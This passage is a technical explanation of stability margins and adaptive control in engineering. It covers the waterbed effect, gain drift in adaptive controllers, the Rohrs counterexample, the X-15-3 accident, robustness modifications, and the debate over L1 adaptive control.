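In the tank example, a lower gain gives a larger margin and a larger standing error. A cleverer controller can improve the exchange, but cannot avoid it altogether. The reason is a result known as Bode's sensitivity integral, after the American engineer Hendrik Bode. Feedback reduces disturbances at frequencies where the sensitivity S has a magnitude below 1, and amplifies them where the magnitude is above 1. For a plant that is stable when left alone, and a loop whose gain falls quickly enough at high frequencies,

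∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

A controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it elsewhere. On a logarithmic scale, the areas of suppression and amplification are equal for a stable plant, but the area of amplification is larger for an unstable one such as the Wright Flyer.

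Model error prevents the designer from spreading the amplification over a very wide band, where it would do little harm. The loop's gain has to be small wherever the model is unreliable, so S is close to 1 there. Suppose that this region starts at 5 radians per second. A controller that reduces disturbances tenfold up to 1 radian per second must then amplify them by a factor of at least 1.8 somewhere between 1 and 5 radians per second. Extending the tenfold reduction to 2 radians per second raises this minimum to 4.6. Since |S| is 1 divided by the distance from L to −1, L must come within 0.56 of −1 in the first case and within 0.22 in the second.

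Sometimes designers cannot find an acceptable compromise. NASA's *Flying Through Periods of Instability* describes this problem with Ares-I, a planned crew rocket. Propellant slosh in the spacecraft on top was destabilising, and standard design methods could not produce a controller with sufficient gain and phase margins that also met the performance requirements.

### A flight test of relaxed margins

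Flight tests of the CH-47F helicopter had suggested that an aircraft could handle well with less than the required margins. Mansur and colleagues therefore tested whether better resistance to disturbances such as gusts was worth a smaller margin. They used a Black Hawk helicopter with an experimental electronic control system that let them change how the aircraft responded to disturbances while keeping its response to the pilot's stick nearly the same.

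An optimisation program produced a standard family of controllers, which had to keep a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45 degrees, and a relaxed family, which needed only 4 dB and 35 degrees. All their other requirements started out the same. The researchers then raised the required disturbance rejection and crossover frequency in steps until the program could no longer meet every requirement. On a scale where 0 is the original requirement, the standard family reached 0.4 and the relaxed family 0.6, so the smaller margins allowed better disturbance rejection.

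For the flight test, the researchers chose the standard design at 0.2 and the relaxed design at 0.5. Two pilots flew five manoeuvres with each design and with an older baseline controller. The researchers varied the order and, as far as possible, did not tell the pilots which controller was active. The pilots gave ratings on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which lower numbers are better. A rating of 3 means that the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement, and a 4 means that its deficiencies warrant improvement.

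| Manoeuvre | Standard margins | Relaxed margins |
|---|---|---|
| Precision hover | 3 | 4 |
| Hovering turn | 3 | 2.5 |
| Sideways reposition | 3.25 | 4 |
| Depart and abort | 3 | 4 |
| Vertical manoeuvre | 3 | 3 |

The pilots generally preferred the standard design, which they found more natural and predictable. With the relaxed design, the helicopter "felt more nervous" and they tended to overcontrol it. In one pair of sideways runs by the same pilot, the run with the standard design was about two seconds faster.

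The test was small, and the two designs differed in disturbance rejection as well as in margin, so the ratings cannot separate the two effects. They do suggest that stronger disturbance rejection was not worth the lost margin on this helicopter, at least in hover and at low speed. The ratings concern handling and do not show how much more likely an instability is at 4 dB than at 6 dB. The researchers also flew both controllers on a single helicopter whose dynamics they had already measured in detail, whereas a margin has to cover aircraft that differ from the model in unmeasured ways.

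## How an adaptive controller can drive itself unstable

An adaptive controller changes its own gain, so it can use up its stability margin even when the plant stays the same. The stability proof for the standard design assumes an exact description of the plant. Noise, a small disturbance or a delay that the description leaves out can push the gain past the stability limit.

### Model reference adaptive control

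In model reference adaptive control, the designers specify how they want the plant to respond, and the controller adjusts its settings until the plant responds that way. Take a plant with one unknown constant, a:

dx/dt = a·x + u

Here x is the output and u is the control signal. If a is positive, the plant is unstable when left alone. The controller repeats four steps continuously:

1. A reference model calculates the desired response x_m to a command r, for example from dx_m/dt = −2x_m + 2r.
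2. The controller subtracts this from the measured output to get the tracking error, e = x − x_m.
3. An update law changes the feedback gain k according to dk/dt = γ·x·e. The constant γ is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast k changes.
4. The controller sends the plant the control signal u = −k·x + 2r.

The plant behaves exactly like the reference model when k equals its ideal value, k\* = a + 2. The controller cannot calculate k\* because a is unknown, but the update law moves k in a sensible direction. For example, if x is positive and above the model's output, k rises and the correction becomes stronger.

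The stability proof uses a method of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The idea is to find a quantity that behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction: it is never negative, and it never increases. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives

de/dt = −2e − (k − k\*)·x

A suitable "energy" combines the tracking error with the error in the gain:

V = e²/2 + (k − k\*)²/(2γ)

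Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −2e² − (k − k\*)·x·e + (k − k\*)·(dk/dt)/γ

Substituting the update law cancels the last two terms and leaves dV/dt = −2e². So V never increases, and both the tracking error and the gain stay bounded. Because V starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, the integral of 2e² over all time is finite. If the command is bounded, e cannot change arbitrarily fast, so it must approach zero.

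The proof does not show that k reaches k\*. With no command or disturbance, x decays to zero and the update law stops changing k, whatever value k has reached.

The proof also gives no reason to adapt slowly. If e starts at zero and k starts 3 units from its ideal value, e can never exceed 3/√γ. Raising γ from 10 to 1,000 reduces this bound from 0.95 to 0.095. In practice, fast adaptation has drawbacks. Nguyen and Boskovic, in *Bounded Linear Stability Margin Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Adaptive Control*, simulated an aircraft that had lost a quarter of its left wing. A very high adaptation gain reduced the tracking error but added high-frequency oscillations. They also calculated that the phase margin shrinks as the gain rises.

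The cancellation works only if the equation for e is exactly right. The plant must really be first-order, with a constant a. The control signal must act at once, with the sign and strength the designers assumed, and the actuator must be able to deliver whatever the controller orders. The measurement must be free of noise, and nothing else may disturb the plant. If a disturbance d does act on it, the result becomes

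dV/dt = −2e² + e·d

This is positive whenever e has the same sign as d and less than half its magnitude. V can then increase while the tracking error stays small, because the gain can grow.

### Drift in the integrator with a delay

The tank from earlier, an integrator whose controller acts after a delay of 0.1 s, violates these assumptions. It becomes unstable at k = 15.7. Suppose its designers overlook the delay and use the adaptive controller above. For an integrator a = 0, so the ideal gain is 2. If the controller only has to hold the level steady, r and x_m are both zero, and the update law reduces to

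dk/dt = γ·y²

where y is the measured deviation. French, Ilchmann and Ryan (2005), in *Robustness in the graph topology of a common adaptive controller*, study the control law u = −ky with an adapting k on a class of finite-dimensional linear plants. An integrator belongs to that class, but an integrator with a pure delay does not, because predicting its behaviour takes the whole recent history of the signal instead of a finite set of variables.

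With a perfect sensor, k would rise while there was a deviation to correct and then stop. A real sensor always has some noise, and y² is never negative, so the noise pushes k upwards and nothing brings it back down. With γ = 10 and a mean-square measurement of 0.01 from noise alone, k rises by about 0.1 every second:

| Time | Gain k | Gain margin | Standing error from a small leak, relative to the start | Time for a disturbance to shrink to 37% |
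|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 | 17.9 dB | 1.0 | 0.39 s |
| 59 s | 7.85 | 6 dB | 0.25 | 0.21 s |
| 91 s | 11.1 | 3 dB | 0.18 | 0.41 s |
| 130 s | 15.0 | 0.4 dB | 0.13 | 3.1 s |
| 137 s | 15.7 | 0 dB | never settles | never |

(Each row treats k as constant at that moment, which is reasonable while it changes slowly.)

For most of this time, control of the tank level seems to improve. After 91 seconds the tank recovers from disturbances about as fast as it did at the start, and its standing error has fallen by 82%. The gain margin has meanwhile dropped from 17.9 dB to 3 dB, but someone watching only the level would conclude that the adaptation was working. Recovery becomes obviously slower only in the last few seconds. Instability would come slightly sooner than the table suggests, because a loop close to its limit amplifies noise. Once the oscillations start to grow, y² grows with them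 and k rises even faster.

Lowering the adaptation gain to γ = 1 only delays the failure, which then takes about 23 minutes. The failure also occurs with a perfect sensor if the tank has a steady leak. A leak of 0.3 units per second leaves a standing deviation of 0.3/k, so with γ = 10 the gain k rises at 0.9/k² per second. The rise slows as k grows but never stops, and k reaches 15.7 after about 24 minutes. A common remedy is to switch off adaptation while the error is small enough to be noise.

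A command can also limit the drift. Suppose the controller has to keep the level at a steady value r, using the full update law dk/dt = γ·x·e. If k is too high, the level settles below the reference model's output, so the error e is negative and k comes down. With r = 1 and the same noise, this correction balances the drift at a gain of about 2.02, very close to the ideal. The correction weakens as the command gets smaller. Below r = 0.2, twice the typical size of the noise, it can't balance the drift at any gain, and k rises until the loop fails. A controller may therefore run safely for years and then become unstable when the command stays small.

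### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

By the early 1980s researchers had stability proofs for many adaptive controllers. *Robustness of continuous-time adaptive control algorithms in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that those proofs do not guarantee stability when the real plant has unmodelled high-frequency dynamics. A sinusoidal disturbance at the plant's output, at any frequency, or even a constant offset, could make the loop gain increase without bound until it excited the unmodelled dynamics and the system became unstable. Sinusoidal commands at particular frequencies could do the same. The paper concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence in practical designs.

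They explain that the equations for the output and parameter errors contain two operators with infinite gain. In the tank, for example, small but persistent noise makes k rise without limit. When the known part of a loop has infinite gain, the small-gain theorem cannot guarantee stability, however small the unmodelled dynamics are.

The drift in the tank corresponds to the first kind of signal, the output disturbance. The tank can also illustrate the second. Let the command be a sine wave, r = sin(ωt), with no noise and no leak. If adaptation is slow compared with the loop, averaging x·e over a cycle shows that k moves towards

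k = 2 + ω·sin(ωτ) + (ω²/2)·(1 − cos(ωτ))

Without the delay τ this would be 2 at every frequency, as the designers intended. With a delay of 0.1 s it depends strongly on the command:

| Frequency of the command | Gain that adaptation leads to | Gain margin there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rad/s | 2.1 | 17.5 dB |
| 3 rad/s | 3.1 | 14.1 dB |
| 5 rad/s | 5.9 | 8.5 dB |
| 7 rad/s | 12.3 | 2.1 dB |
| 7.7 rad/s | 15.7 | 0 dB |

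The delay makes the tank respond late, which creates tracking error. The update law can change only the gain k, so it raises k, even though no value of k can remove a delay. For a command at 15.7 radians per second, where the tank and its delay produce 180 degrees of lag, the formula gives a gain of 141, nine times the stability limit. With γ = 10, k would climb from 2 to the limit of 15.7 in about 40 seconds.

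The result set off a long argument, and Rohrs and colleagues' paper appeared with a closing commentary by Karl Åström because of the research it had generated. Much of the debate concerned persistent excitation, the condition that the signals in the loop keep varying enough to determine every parameter being adapted. With persistent excitation, a parameter that drifts away from its ideal value produces a tracking error that pulls it back, as the steady command did for the tank. (A steady command is enough there because only one parameter adapts. A controller with more parameters needs a richer signal.)

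But persistent excitation is not sufficient. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) explain that the earlier theory also required a certain transfer function in the loop to be strictly positive real, which roughly means that it never shifts a sine wave by 90 degrees or more, and that small unmodelled time constants can destroy this property. In the tank example, every command in the table keeps the single gain under constant correction, but commands above 7.7 radians per second move it towards an unstable value. The excitation therefore has to be at frequencies where the model is accurate. On an aircraft, engineers cannot simply inject extra test signals to ensure this, because the signals may disturb the flight or excite structural vibrations.

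Other researchers changed the controller instead. Rohrs's example became a standard test for such redesigns, and *L1 adaptive control* uses it as a benchmark for the trade-off between robustness and performance. A later MIT thesis by Hussain derives conditions under which adaptation has a clear advantage over a fixed controller. The advantage appears when the effect of unmodelled dynamics is small, because the controller can then learn the uncertain parameters, which reduces tracking errors and improves robustness margins. The counterexample therefore does not rule out adaptive control, but it means that a proof for the idealised plant is not enough to show that a real loop is safe.

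### The loss of X-15-3

An adaptive controller had already contributed to a fatal accident. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Only the third of the three aircraft, X-15-3, had the MH-96, an adaptive flight control system built by Minneapolis-Honeywell.

An aircraft's control surfaces have little effect in thin air at high altitude and a strong effect in dense air, so the best gain varies greatly during a flight. The MH-96, the adaptive controller on X-15-3, compared measured rotation rates with those of a reference model and fed the difference back through a variable gain in each axis (pitch, roll and yaw). *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains that the system raised these gains until it detected signs of instability and then lowered them. Pilots generally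 rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the two X-15s with fixed-gain systems, especially during re-entry.

*Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) reconstructs the rule in more detail. A filter picks out oscillations in the control signal at around 0.5 Hz, where instability was likely to appear. The gain falls if their size exceeds a fixed threshold and rises otherwise. It has upper and lower bounds, and it can fall faster than it rises. Unlike the update law for the tank, this rule can correct a gain that is too high. But it is designed to keep the gain near its critical value, so the aircraft has little gain margin and depends on oscillations being detected in time. The system also had no stability proof.

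On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 to 266,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the flight. About a minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe on the wingtip began arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights for the flight computer and instruments came on. The aircraft slowly drifted off its heading, while ground controllers, who had no heading display, told Adams he was in good shape. The aircraft entered a spin at 230,000 feet and Mach 5.

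Adams came out of the spin at 118,000 feet in an inverted dive, high enough to have a good chance of recovering, according to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. The control surfaces swung between the ends of their travel at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The oscillation kept the gain changer from reducing the pitching motion as the air grew denser. About 17 seconds after the oscillation began, the aircraft started to break up under loads of more than 15 g, and Adams was killed.

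According to NASA's summary, the accident board attributed the heading error to distraction, a misreading of the instruments and possibly vertigo. It found that the electrical disturbance had degraded the controls and added to Adams's workload, and that the MH-96 then caused the break-up. Its two major recommendations, however, were a heading display for ground controllers and medical screening of pilots for vertigo. Aviation Week's *X-15 Crash Spurs Adaptive Control Study* (1968) printed part of the board's findings, and its headline suggests that the crash also prompted a study of adaptive control.

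Four decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky put more weight on a sudden change in the plant. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and assumed that the electrical disturbance had made the right-hand pitch and roll surface 80% less effective. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, went into a spinning dive and developed a limit cycle in the adaptive gain system. Dydek and colleagues conclude that the failure moved the aircraft's dynamics so far from the design model that no gain available to the MH-96 was adequate. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller based on a Lyapunov proof, the simulated aircraft completed its flight despite the same failure.

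The simulation shows only that such a failure could have produced much of what happened. The 80% loss is an assumption, and it lasts for the rest of the simulated flight, whereas on Barshi and colleagues' timeline the arcing stopped 44 seconds before the limit cycle began. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the spin or Adams's recovery from the spin. The comparison also favours the modern controller because Dydek designed it specifically for lost actuator effectiveness and limited actuator travel. The actuator model limits how far the surfaces can move but not how fast, although the real surfaces were moving at their maximum speed during the limit cycle. The MIT work's claim that all of the X-15's flights would have been safe with the modern controller is therefore too strong.

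NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the only fatal aerospace flight accident to that date on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi and colleagues trace it to arcing in equipment that nobody had tested for high-altitude conditions, and to the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to alert Adams to the problem. They find no evidence that disorientation impaired him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, but they agree with the board that the MH-96's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They add that the system had a known tendency to oscillate at or near its maximum gain. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he switched to the manual control stick and apparently forgot. They conclude that the oscillation would probably not have happened if he had disengaged it.

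## Bounds built into adaptive laws

Designers can stop an adaptive gain from drifting if they know how strong the noise is, or how high the gain can safely go. They put that knowledge into the update law as a number, and the protection lasts as long as the number fits the plant. For the tank, an integrator whose controller acts after an overlooked delay of 0.1 s, the unprotected law was dk/dt = γ·y², where y is the measured deviation. The standard remedies replace the right-hand side:

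| Remedy | New value of dk/dt | What the designers have to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | γ·(y² − δ²) if y is outside ±δ, otherwise 0 | The largest noise or disturbance |
| Sigma-modification | γ·y² − σ·k | The average of y² |
| e-modification | γ·y² − ν·(size of y)·k | The average size of y |
| Projection | γ·y² until k reaches a cap, then 0 | The highest safe gain |
| Normalisation | γ·y²/(1 + y²/c²) | The signal size above which to slow adaptation |

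In the examples, γ is 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, k starts at 2, and the loop becomes unstable at k = 15.7.

### Dead zones

A dead zone switches adaptation off when the error e is small. This works because, in the stability proof, a disturbance d can raise the "energy" V only while e is less than half the size of d. If the controller adapts only to errors larger than that, the disturbance cannot push the gain steadily away from its ideal value.

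This guarantee needs an upper limit on d, and Gaussian noise has none. A dead zone of δ = 0.3 is three standard deviations wide on each side, so about 0.3% of samples still fall outside it. They raise k so slowly that the tank would take hours to become unstable, but the protection weakens quickly if the noise grows:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Samples outside ±0.3 | Rise in k per second | Time to instability |
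|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.3% | 0.0005 | 7.6 hours |
| 0.15 | 4.6% | 0.018 | 13 minutes |
| 0.20 | 13% | 0.089 | 2.6 minutes |

The times assume that the noise in y stays the same size as k rises. Doubling the noise makes the drift almost 180 times faster, and the tank then lasts hardly longer than the 137 seconds it lasted with no dead zone and the original noise. A wider dead zone would restore the protection, but the controller would also ignore larger real errors.

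Large disturbances cause a different failure, in which k rises past the stability limit. With a steady leak, k keeps rising until the standing error (the leak divided by k) fits inside the dead zone. For a leak of 0.3 units per second, the error already fits at k = 2, so k stays there. For a leak of 5 units per second, k would have to reach 16.7, which is beyond the stability limit.

Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, note that a dead zone alone gives only local robustness, for limited disturbances and starting conditions. Their method, Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression (DADS), combines a dead zone with a control law whose gain grows with a single adapted number. They prove that the error eventually falls to a level the designer chose and that the gain stays finite, even with no known bound on the disturbance or the plant's parameters. The designer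 must know the sign of each actuator's effect, and the actuators must be able to cancel the disturbance directly.

*Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback Systems* (Karafyllis, Aslanidis and Krstic, 2026) extends the method to plants with some unmeasured dynamics. It describes the mechanism as raising the gain until the output is small enough and then stopping the increase.

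The DADS guarantee does not apply to the tank. *Robust output stability and input-to-output stability based on output dissipation* (2025) gives the DADS law for a plant with one variable, and for a pure integrator this law simplifies to the dead-zone law in the table. The DADS law would therefore raise k to 16.7 for the large leak. A gain this high is harmless in the DADS theorems, where the control signal acts at once, but not in the tank's loop, which has a delay of 0.1 s. The final gain is finite but depends on the unknown disturbance, so the designers cannot calculate the remaining margin in advance.

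### Leakage

Leakage constantly pulls the gain back towards zero, so the gain stays up only while noise keeps raising it. With sigma-modification, the gain settles where these two effects balance, at k = γ·(average of y²)/σ. Setting σ to 0.05 puts this balance at the ideal gain of 2. If the noise doubles, the balance moves to 8, which still leaves almost 6 dB of gain margin. If it triples, the balance moves to 18, and the loop becomes unstable before the gain reaches that value.

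With e-modification, the pull is proportional to the size of the error, so it strengthens as the noise increases. The value of k at balance therefore rises in proportion to the noise rather than to its square. If a setting gives k = 2 at the original noise level, it gives k = 4 when the noise doubles and k = 6 when it triples.

Leakage reduces accuracy because it lowers a correct gain as well as an excessive one. In a quiet tank with σ = 0.05, k would halve every 14 seconds, leaving the controller very weak when the next disturbance arrived. On a plant that is unstable without control, the gain can fall so low that the plant starts to diverge before the growing error raises it again.

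*Practical prescribed-time prescribed performance control with asymptotic convergence* (2026) recovers the lost accuracy by letting the leakage fade after a set time. The error then provably converges to zero. In the tank, though, sensor noise never stops, so the gain would start to drift again as the leakage faded.

According to Karafyllis and Krstic, sigma-modification is the only common change to the update law that doesn't need a known bound on the plant's parameters. *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) proves, for its own controller, that the adapted weights stay bounded with any positive amount of leakage. But a bound on the gain protects a loop only if it is below the gain at which unmodelled dynamics destabilise the loop.

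Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, simulate the counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues with different amounts of leakage, set by σ. With σ = 0.2 the gains settle and the system stays stable, but with σ = 0.1 they drift until it becomes unstable, though more slowly than without leakage. Hovakimyan and colleagues tuned the σ = 0.2 controller for a step command of 1, and its transient response changed dramatically for steps of 2 and 3.

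### Projection and normalisation

Projection confines the adapted parameters to a set that the designers choose in advance. If the update law would move a parameter out of the set, the projection removes the outward part of the movement and leaves the rest. Hovakimyan and colleagues use a smooth version, which gradually weakens the outward part in a thin layer near the boundary and cancels it at the edge. The stability proof still holds if the ideal parameters lie inside the set.

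For the tank, the set is a range of gains. Capping k at 7.85 guarantees a gain margin of 6 dB against noise, leaks and badly chosen commands alike, because k cannot exceed the cap whatever pushes it up. The guarantee depends on the delay:

| Delay | Gain at which the loop becomes unstable | Gain margin at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 31.4 | 12 dB |
| 0.10 s | 15.7 | 6 dB |
| 0.15 s | 10.5 | 2.5 dB |
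| 0.20 s | 7.85 | 0 dB |

At a delay of 0.2 s, the cap of 7.85 is the gain at which the system becomes unstable. The tank would probably operate at that gain, because noise would raise k from 2 to 7.85 in about a minute and keep it there. The cap stops k from drifting higher but doesn't bring it back down. The designers should therefore treat the cap as the normal operating gain. If they lower it to be safe at longer delays, the controller can no longer handle a plant that needs a higher gain.

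Recent designs combine projection with other remedies. *Adaptive Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses a dead zone and projection in one update law. *Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems with Experimental Validation* (2026) combines projection with leakage and includes experiments on a quadcopter. One parameter it adapts is the strength of the control input, which must never reach zero, so the projection keeps the estimate between two positive limits.

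The permitted set can also change during operation. In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025), an identification algorithm updates the set, and the controller moves its estimates into the new set at each update. This can make the limits less conservative as data come in. However, the sets cover only parameters in the model, such as the strength of each actuator. Such an algorithm would not lower the tank's cap when the delay grew unless its model included the delay.

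Unmodelled dynamics produce errors that grow with the signals in the loop, so no fixed dead zone δ is large enough for all of them. Normalisation divides the update by a quantity that grows at least as fast as those errors, which bounds their remaining effect. In the tank with c = 1, a deviation of 3 units then raises k by 9 per second. The original law would raise k by 90 per second, taking it past the stability limit in about 0.15 s. Normalisation hardly affects small signals and would postpone the noise-driven instability by only about four seconds, so designers combine it with one of the other remedies. It also slows adaptation when errors are large, which is when a damaged aircraft might most need fast adaptation.

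### L1 adaptive control

All these remedies leave the adaptive signal connected directly to the plant, so designers still have to limit the adaptation gain γ. L1 adaptive control puts a low-pass filter between the two. Take a plant with one unknown constant θ,

dx/dt = −a·x + u + θ·x

where a is known and the controller has to bring x to zero. The controller does three things continuously:

1. A predictor calculates what x should be doing if the current estimate θ̂ is right: dx̂/dt = −a·x̂ + u + θ̂·x.
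2. An update law corrects the estimate from the prediction error, dθ̂/dt = −γ·x·(x̂ − x), and a projection keeps θ̂ within a known range.
3. A filter with bandwidth ω_c removes the fast part of the correction −θ̂·x before it reaches the plant: du/dt = −ω_c·(u + θ̂·x).

As in the standard design, a high γ keeps the error small, but without the filter it would also send fast oscillations to the actuators. With the filter, the controller does not correct for θ at high frequencies, where the model is unreliable anyway.

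In *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, the method's proponents claim that it allows arbitrarily fast adaptation with a delay margin that stays above zero. Hovakimyan and colleagues illustrate this with a special case in which the controller estimates only a disturbance, which makes the whole loop linear. Their formulas give these margins for a filter bandwidth of 1 radian per second:

| Adaptation gain γ | Phase and delay margin without the filter | Phase and delay margin with the filter |
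|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18°, 0.10 s | 79°, 1.41 s |
| 100 | 5.7°, 0.010 s | 89°, 1.55 s |
| 1,000 | 1.8°, 0.001 s | 90°, 1.57 s |

(The filtered controller also counters disturbances more slowly, so the two columns do not describe equal performance.)

As γ grows, the filtered loop approaches ω_c/s, the transfer function of the tank's loop with the filter bandwidth ω_c in place of the gain k. The delay margin of this limit is π/(2ω_c), which does not depend on γ. The designers fix ω_c before operation, and on a plant with a real delay of 0.1 s, they would have to keep it below 15.7 radians per second.

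Hovakimyan and colleagues report that the gain margin approaches 6.02 dB as γ grows, but that figure also assumes a bandwidth of 1 radian per second. Their formula gives a limiting gain margin of 1 + 1/ω_c, where ω_c is the bandwidth, so at 4 radians per second the margin is only a factor of 1.25, or 1.9 dB.

### The stability-margin theorem

For the full nonlinear controller, Cao and Hovakimyan, in *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller*, prove a lower bound on the delay margin. The theorem has these conditions:

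- The controller measures every variable of the plant, and the unknown terms enter through the same channel as the control signal.
- The unknown parameters are constant and lie in a known set, and the designers know the sign of the actuator's effect.
- The disturbance and its rate of change are bounded.
- The filter C satisfies ‖H·(1 − C)‖·L < 1, where H is the desired response of the plant to its input and L is the largest possible sum of the sizes of the unknown parameters.

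The double bars here denote the L1 norm, the largest factor by which a system can multiply the peak of a signal. The method is named after this norm. Under the condition, the uncertainty that the filter leaves uncorrected shrinks on each trip around the loop, as in the small-gain theorem. In the plant with one unknown, the condition holds if ω_c is more than twice the largest possible θ. A wider range of possible plants therefore requires a faster filter, which reduces the delay margin.

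Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that the adaptive system is stable for any delay shorter than the delay margin of a fixed linear comparison loop, provided γ and the projection range for the disturbance estimate are large enough. The required values depend on the delay, so the theorem does not guarantee that one setting of γ works for every delay up to the margin. Hovakimyan and colleagues note that the required projection range also depends on how far from zero the plant may start.

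The linear loop contains the true parameters, which the designers do not know, so they must use the worst case in the permitted set. For a robot arm, Cao and Hovakimyan calculate a bound of 0.0256 s with the true parameters and 0.005 s over the whole permitted set. Most of the difference comes from allowing the actuator to be up to five times as strong as it really is, which makes the filter about five times as fast. In simulation, the arm remained stable with a delay of 0.1 s, twenty times the guaranteed value. This suggests that the guarantee is very conservative in this case, although one simulated delay does not establish a margin.

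### The dispute over L1

Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, dispute that the filter helps. They analyse a simple plant whose variables the controller can measure, and find that adding the filter worsens the bounds on performance and robustness compared with standard adaptive control. However, a controller with a worse bound may still have a better actual margin. Ioannou and colleagues also argue that very high adaptation gains make the update law difficult to compute reliably and the system less robust to unmodelled dynamics.

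Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, go further. Their argument is short for the plant with one unknown. The plant's equation says that u + θ·x equals dx/dt + a·x. Substituting this into the filter's equation gives

du/dt = −ω_c·(dx/dt + a·x) − ω_c·(θ̂ − θ)·x

The first term is an ordinary proportional-integral (PI) controller with known, fixed gains ω_c and ω_c·a. The second term contains all the effects of adaptation, and Ortega and Panteley prove that it decays to zero if the signals in the loop stay bounded. They also prove that if the fixed PI controller does not stabilise the plant, the L1 controller cannot keep its signals bounded. Their *When is a Parameterized Controller Suitable for Adaptive Control?* (2014) shows that standard model reference controllers with a filter at the plant input also have an equivalent form without the unknown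 parameters.

Hovakimyan's group published detailed rebuttals of the theoretical claims made by Ioannou and colleagues and in an earlier paper by Ortega and Panteley. The two sides nevertheless agree on much of the mathematics. In their 2011 article, Hovakimyan and colleagues derive a limiting controller without unknown parameters and compare it to a disturbance observer, a standard non-adaptive design. *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers* (2014), which Hovakimyan co-wrote, concedes that "adaptive" may be the wrong word for the linear special case.

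Proponents of L1 control have shown that fast estimation does not have to eliminate the delay margin if a filter limits what reaches the plant. This margin comes from the filter, however, and critics have shown that a fixed controller can have it too. In the linear special case, the fixed controller is more robust because its gain margin is infinite, while the L1 controller's approaches a finite limit. Neither result shows which controller behaves better just after a sudden failure, because the critics' equivalence holds only once the adaptive term has died away.

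NASA's AirSTAR programme, which uses a remotely piloted scale model of an airliner, provides some evidence on failures. In *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System*, Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues designed the L1 controller's filters to give a delay margin of at least 0.1 s and a gain margin of 6 dB. In a simulator, a pilot had to raise the nose to a given angle and hold it while the researchers made the aircraft progressively less stable. Once the aircraft had lost its natural pitch stability, the pilot rated the L1 controller 4 on the Cooper-Harper scale, but the aircraft was close to uncontrollable with the baseline controller. The trial was preliminary, with no practice or repeat runs. The baseline was a PI-based design but not the particular PI controller to which L1 converges, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of adaptation from that of a well-chosen filter.

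## Measuring the stability margin of a controller that is adapting

Gain and phase margins assume that a sine wave's gain and phase lag depend only on its frequency, as in a linear loop with fixed settings. In an adaptive loop, they also depend on the wave's amplitude and when it starts, because the controller adjusts its settings in response to the signals it receives. In *Stability and Performance Metrics for Adaptive Flight Control*, Stepanyan, Krishnakumar and colleagues accept the ordinary margins for an adaptive controller only after engineers switch off the adaptation or its parameters settle.

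An engineer can freeze the parameters at each instant and calculate the margins of the resulting fixed loop. These frozen-time margins can be much too high or much too low.

### A system that is stable at every instant and still diverges

The classic counterexample comes from the mathematicians Markus and Yamabe, and the University of Pittsburgh's *Homework 5* includes it as an exercise. Two deviations, x₁ and x₂, obey

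dx₁/dt = (−1 + 1.5 cos²t)·x₁ + (1 − 1.5 sin t cos t)·x₂

dx₂/dt = (−1 − 1.5 sin t cos t)·x₁ + (−1 + 1.5 sin²t)·x₂

Freezing the coefficients at their values at some time t gives a system whose eigenvalues determine whether deviations grow or shrink. These eigenvalues satisfy λ² + 0.5λ + 0.5 = 0 for every t, so λ = −0.25 ± 0.66j. Because the real part is negative, every frozen system is stable, and deviations decay at the same rate in each, falling to 37% in about four seconds.

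But the equations also have the solution

x₁ = −e^(t/2)·cos t, x₂ = e^(t/2)·sin t

Substituting the solution into the right side of the first equation gives e^(t/2)·(sin t − 0.5 cos t), which is the derivative of x₁, and the second equation works out the same way. This solution doubles every 1.4 seconds and grows about 150-fold in ten seconds.

Josić and Rosenbaum, in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*, give a geometric explanation. In each frozen system, the deviation spirals inwards along a stretched path and moves away from zero during part of each turn. At t = 0, a deviation along the x₁ axis initially grows at a rate of 0.5 per second. With frozen coefficients, it would soon turn into a direction where it shrinks. But the changing coefficients rotate the growing and shrinking directions at exactly the speed that keeps the deviation in a growing direction.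 In coordinates that rotate with these directions, the equations are dy₁/dt = 0.5y₁ and dy₂/dt = −y₂.

The outcome depends on how fast the coefficients rotate:

| Rotation speed | Growth rate of the frozen system | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|
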